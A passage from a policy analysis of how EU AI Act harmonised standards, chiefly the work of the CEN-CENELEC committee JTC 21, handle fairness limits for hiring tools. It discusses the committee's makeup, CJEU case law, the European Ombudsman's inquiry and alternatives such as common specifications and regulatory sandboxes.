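But the presumption of conformity also protects whatever limit a provider sets by following the procedure. In the earlier example, the 14-point gap in selection rates fell within the provider's own limit of 15 points. If the Commission had cited prEN 18228 and the provider had followed every step in setting that limit, the market surveillance authority would have to presume that the provider had met the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers. To object under the AI Act, the authority would have to show that the criteria were not objective, that the evidence was weak or that the risk was still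 unacceptable.

The Commission's request would allow a separate standard for hiring tools, with its own metrics and levels, but does not require JTC 21 to write one.

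## Who should decide what counts as fair

If JTC 21 wrote a standard that set a minimum level of fairness for hiring tools, it would be deciding how many good applicants a tool may overlook, and from which groups. Critics argue that a private committee should not make that decision. One campaign group took the objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026.

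### The objection to private standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, think the associations' standard-setting system works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They object to using it where the provider's interests conflict with other people's. A lift manufacturer and its passengers both want the cables to hold. But the maker of a CV-screening tool loses little when the tool overlooks a suitable applicant, so a committee with many such companies on it has less reason to choose a strict limit.

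Critics also doubt that standards bodies know enough about rights. Before the Act was final, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that these bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy for such decisions. According to *Standardised bias?*, the experts arguably have no mandate to settle the open questions about bias on their own, but if they wait for everyone with a stake to agree, they may never finish, because even specialists dispute what bias is.

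The best-known figures on who sits on the committee, JTC 21, come from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the group searched online and found 143 people who claimed to be involved.

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
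| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives work for European firms, most of which seem to have sent only one person. Nearly a quarter work for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The number of participants a company has matters because the working groups look for consensus. A multinational can join several national delegations through its offices in different countries. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to declare who pays them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, says that drafting often starts without an existing text. A company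 that already has an internal policy on bias can then supply the first draft. These are the recollections of a few participants, and outsiders can't check them because the minutes are confidential.

The headcount is also uncertain because people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to the campaign group that industry was still in the majority.

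The two counts differ less than they appear to. If everyone in the table who wasn't from a company or consultancy belonged to one of the questionnaire's four groups, those groups would make up 45%. A few self-employed consultants who described themselves as independent could explain the remaining difference. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many experts answered. Neither count measures who wrote the text, which matters more than who attended.

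### Two rulings by the Court of Justice

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), case C-613/14, an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU about the harmonised standard for the stone. The CJEU held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It relied partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and its check of the final drafts.

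The ruling has applied to EN 18286 since the standard was cited in October 2026. If two national authorities disagreed about whether a provider's acceptance limit was "verifiable" under it, a national court could ask the CJEU what the word means.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), case C-588/21 P, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. The CJEU ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards form part of EU law and people must have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose such standards, so anyone can now ask it for EN 18286.

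Both rulings concern finished standards, in which the committee has already made its choices. If a women's organisation reads the bias standard after it has been cited and finds that it ignores parental leave, the public enquiry is already over. The organisation would have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to object.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under its proposal, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The public would be able to read minutes and working documents, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests on the committee.

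The European Commission (2025) told the campaign group in writing that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce or for how they produce it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and found this position hard to reconcile with recent case law.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check each standard before citing it. But it said it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements.

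That distinction can be applied to the strength of a cable, but not to fairness. Setting the permitted gap between groups in a hiring tool at five or 15 percentage points is both a technical choice and a judgement about how much unequal treatment is tolerable. If the Commission treats the number as technical, it leaves that judgement to the committee. Treating it as a legal matter would oblige the Commission to say what the Act requires, which it has not yet done.

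The Commission declined to release agendas, minutes and affiliations, saying that it did not hold them. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and some can open the committee's online platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission therefore has no official figures on the balance of interests that it is supposed to monitor. It also argued that it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents in any case, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In its view, the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling doesn't support disclosure, since a draft has no legal effect before citation.

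Anjinho was not satisfied on this point. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the CJEU had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

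The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

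The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, and she can't order the Commission to follow her suggestions. Her finding is a success for the Commission, which had to explain its monitoring in detail. But the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether a private committee, even a better-supervised one, should set a limit on unequal treatment.

### The case for the standards process

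Public officials have a say before a standard takes legal effect. In February 2025, about a dozen of them reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and links to one another. For the final review, the European Commission will use a checklist it has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification.

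A strict reviewer could use that checklist to object to the risk management draft, which lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. A lenient reviewer could reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the draft requires the provider to justify it. The Commission can use the checklist to justify sending back a vague standard, but not to decide how large a gap is fair.

There is some evidence that the Commission will oppose what large companies want. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies prefer European standards that stay close to international ones. But the Commission rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for conformity with the Act, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead.

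If a poor standard gets through, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, but an individual applicant or an equality body cannot. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

Civil society also has more influence than its share of seats suggests. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, takes part too. The EU pays an average of €366,000 a year to the trade union confederation and €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC for standardisation work on every subject from toys to AI. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. A charity has to find a grant to fund an expert's three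 years on a committee, which a company can treat as an investment.

The Commission's argument for industry's role is partly convincing. Its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and leave it without people who know how these systems fail. But publishing each expert's employer and clients would exclude nobody. The Commission's only objection to publication is that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The standards bodies earn money by selling documents, and it's hard to see how a list of names would reduce those sales.

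Ongoing standards projects are confidential, so until a draft reaches public enquiry, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) can only refer readers to their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC point out that they have published more about the AI standards than usual, including a website and this newsletter.

The best argument for the standardisation process is that until a standard exists, each provider decides what counts as fair, with even more freedom and no common method of measurement. A large company can pay lawyers to defend its interpretation of the Act, while a small one has to guess. A flawed standard with good measurement methods could therefore protect applicants better than no standard, unless it were so lenient that the presumption of conformity made bad limits harder to challenge.

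### Alternatives to the present arrangement

The table compares five proposals, most of which could be combined.

| Proposal | Who would choose the metric | Who would choose the threshold | Who could contest the choice | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for procedures, records and triggers | The provider, with written reasons | The provider | Market surveillance authorities | Whether an authority would overturn a well-documented but lenient limit |
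| Common specifications | The Commission, with the member states | The Commission, if it sets one | Member states and the EU courts | Whether the Commission could agree on numbers and keep them current |
| Public self-reporting with a badge | Whoever designs the reporting form | The provider, unless the badge requires a minimum | Anyone who reads the results | Whether employers would choose fairer tools |
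| Regulatory sandboxes | The provider, with an authority's guidance | The provider, with an authority's guidance | Few outsiders, unless the report is public | Whether lessons from a few volunteers suit everyone else |
| Standards for one sector | A committee for that sector | The same committee, if it can agree | Commenters in the enquiry; later, member states and Parliament | Whether the sector could agree on a number |

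**Procedures, records and triggers.** The standard would require the provider to name the person who chooses a limit, record the reasons and act when certain events occur. For example, the provider might have to investigate within ten days if the selection gap exceeded its limit for two weeks in a row. The committee would not have to decide what is fair. This proposal is close to what JTC 21 is already writing, so it is the easiest to carry out.

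It is also the proposal that changes least. Hallensleben admits that a focus on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak says more bluntly that a company "can tick all the boxes" and the harm may still be there. If the provider sets its limit at 15 points, a 14-point gap triggers nothing. The standard could avoid this by adding triggers that the provider doesn't control, such as a request from an equality body or any gap clearly larger than chance would produce.

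**Common specifications.** Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write the technical detail itself, provided that both of these conditions hold:

- The Commission has requested a standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights.
- The Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.

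JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline, and a standard on bias may not be ready before the rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027. The Commission could therefore probably justify a specification on bias, though opponents would say that a few more months is a reasonable period. The Commission no longer has this option for quality management, because EN 18286 is already in the Official Journal.

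The Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, academics and civil society, and put the text to a committee of member states. Providers that followed the common specification would gain the same presumption of conformity as with a standard. Those that didn't would have to show that their own solution was at least equivalent, so a fairness threshold in a common specification would be harder to ignore than one in a standard. Because the Commission would write the specification, it could no longer answer a request for the drafts by saying that it doesn't hold them.

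Yeung and Shaw want to use this route for politically contested standards and leave ordinary technical ones to the standards bodies. They call for further work on the criteria for choosing between the two. Those criteria will not be easy to set, because one standard may contain both technical and political questions. A standard for CV readers, for example, might cover how to calculate the error rate, which is a matter for engineers, and also how many more errors a reader may make on Portuguese CVs than on Dutch ones, which is a political question.

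*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), takes the opposite view. The board wants harmonised standards to remain the normal method, with common specifications limited to well-defined exceptions. It also wants clearer safeguards for openness and legitimacy when the Commission drafts them. That concern is fair, since companies can lobby the Commission too. Corporate Europe Observatory itself argues that lobbying severely weakened the Act while EU institutions were writing it. Moving the decision to the Commission wouldn't remove that pressure, but it would at least make clear who was accountable for the result.

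In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications under Article 41. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could include worked examples for hiring tools, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 rules for all European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists common specifications and new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the proposal's main elements. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late to open up the drafting of the first AI standards.

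**Public self-reporting.** Teodorescu and colleagues, who pointed out that the Act names no fairness measure, propose requiring companies to publish their fairness results and display a badge. For the CV-screening tool, the provider would publish the selection rates of 38% and 24% alongside its equal error rates. An employer could then compare products, and a rejected applicant who knew which tool the employer had used could look up the figures.

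Publishing fairness figures would have to be compulsory, because a provider that volunteered a gap of 14 points would give evidence to anyone who wanted to raise a presumption of discrimination, while a rival that published nothing would look better. Even if every provider published, the figures would be comparable only if they all tested on similar data. If one provider reported a ratio of 0.63 from real applications and another reported 0.95 from CVs it wrote itself, the second tool would look much fairer, but the difference might come from the test data.

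If the badge only confirms that the provider has published its results, some employers will mistake it for a certificate of fairness. If it requires a minimum result, there is still the question of who should set that minimum.

In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of the Act, providers can develop and test a system under a national authority's supervision before they sell it. The authority gives guidance on risks to fundamental rights, then writes a report on the results. Other authorities must consider that report favourably. A provider that follows the guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, but remains liable for harm to others. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues take up the idea of learning from such sandboxes in *MARLA*.

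This is the only proposal in which a public authority would normally examine a provider's fairness limit before the first sale. After examining 20 hiring tools, an authority would know which gaps are common, which are avoidable and what it takes to avoid them. No committee could work that out from first principles. The authority could object to a limit of 15 points because most comparable tools stay within six.

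But sandboxes are voluntary, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to join one. The report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. Without publication, each authority would develop private rules of thumb, and a provider could look for the country with the most lenient ones. Applicants and trade unions would also have no guaranteed part in the discussion.

*Standardised bias?* argues that fairness depends so much on context that providers will probably need many standards documents to get meaningful help. A standard only for hiring tools could specify the reference population, the groups to compare and the definition of a suitable applicant. A numerical limit would then make more sense than one meant to cover both exam grading and border control.

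Hiring may be a good place to try this, because employers and trade unions already negotiate over working conditions. Both could take part, along with equality bodies and job seekers. In a narrower field, however, only the vendors may be able to afford to send several experts. JTC 21 is also late with its general standards, so it is unlikely to be able to write separate ones for each use in Annex III soon.

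### Changing the requirements themselves

All five proposals accept the Act's requirements and look for a better way to specify them. Raposo wants the requirements themselves changed. On this view, the Omnibus was a missed opportunity to change them, and any benefit from the postponement will be temporary.

That is largely right about thresholds. The extra time lets JTC 21 finish its measurement methods, which will help engineers, but no public draft contains a fairness threshold for it to finish.

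There are still good reasons to keep the requirements. Discrimination law has remained useful despite its general wording. Courts have applied phrases such as "particular disadvantage" for decades, with some inconsistency, and have used them to decide cases that no legislator foresaw. Removing the duty to examine data for bias would also leave employers facing the same discrimination lawsuits, with less information from the provider about how the tool treats different groups.

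It is also too early to tell which of these requirements are unworkable and which are merely unfamiliar, because no Annex III provider has yet had to meet them. Another revision would take time. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though it left most of the high-risk requirements unchanged. Companies that have already prepared would have to wait for the new text to know whether their work had been worthwhile.

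Article 41 allows the Commission to step in when standards fail but does not require it to. Legislators could keep the duties in Article 10 and amend only Article 41, so that the Commission would have to set a fairness threshold for hiring tools if no standard had done so by a fixed date. Companies, trade unions and equality bodies would then know to lobby the Commission over the threshold, and to sue it if the threshold was indefensible.
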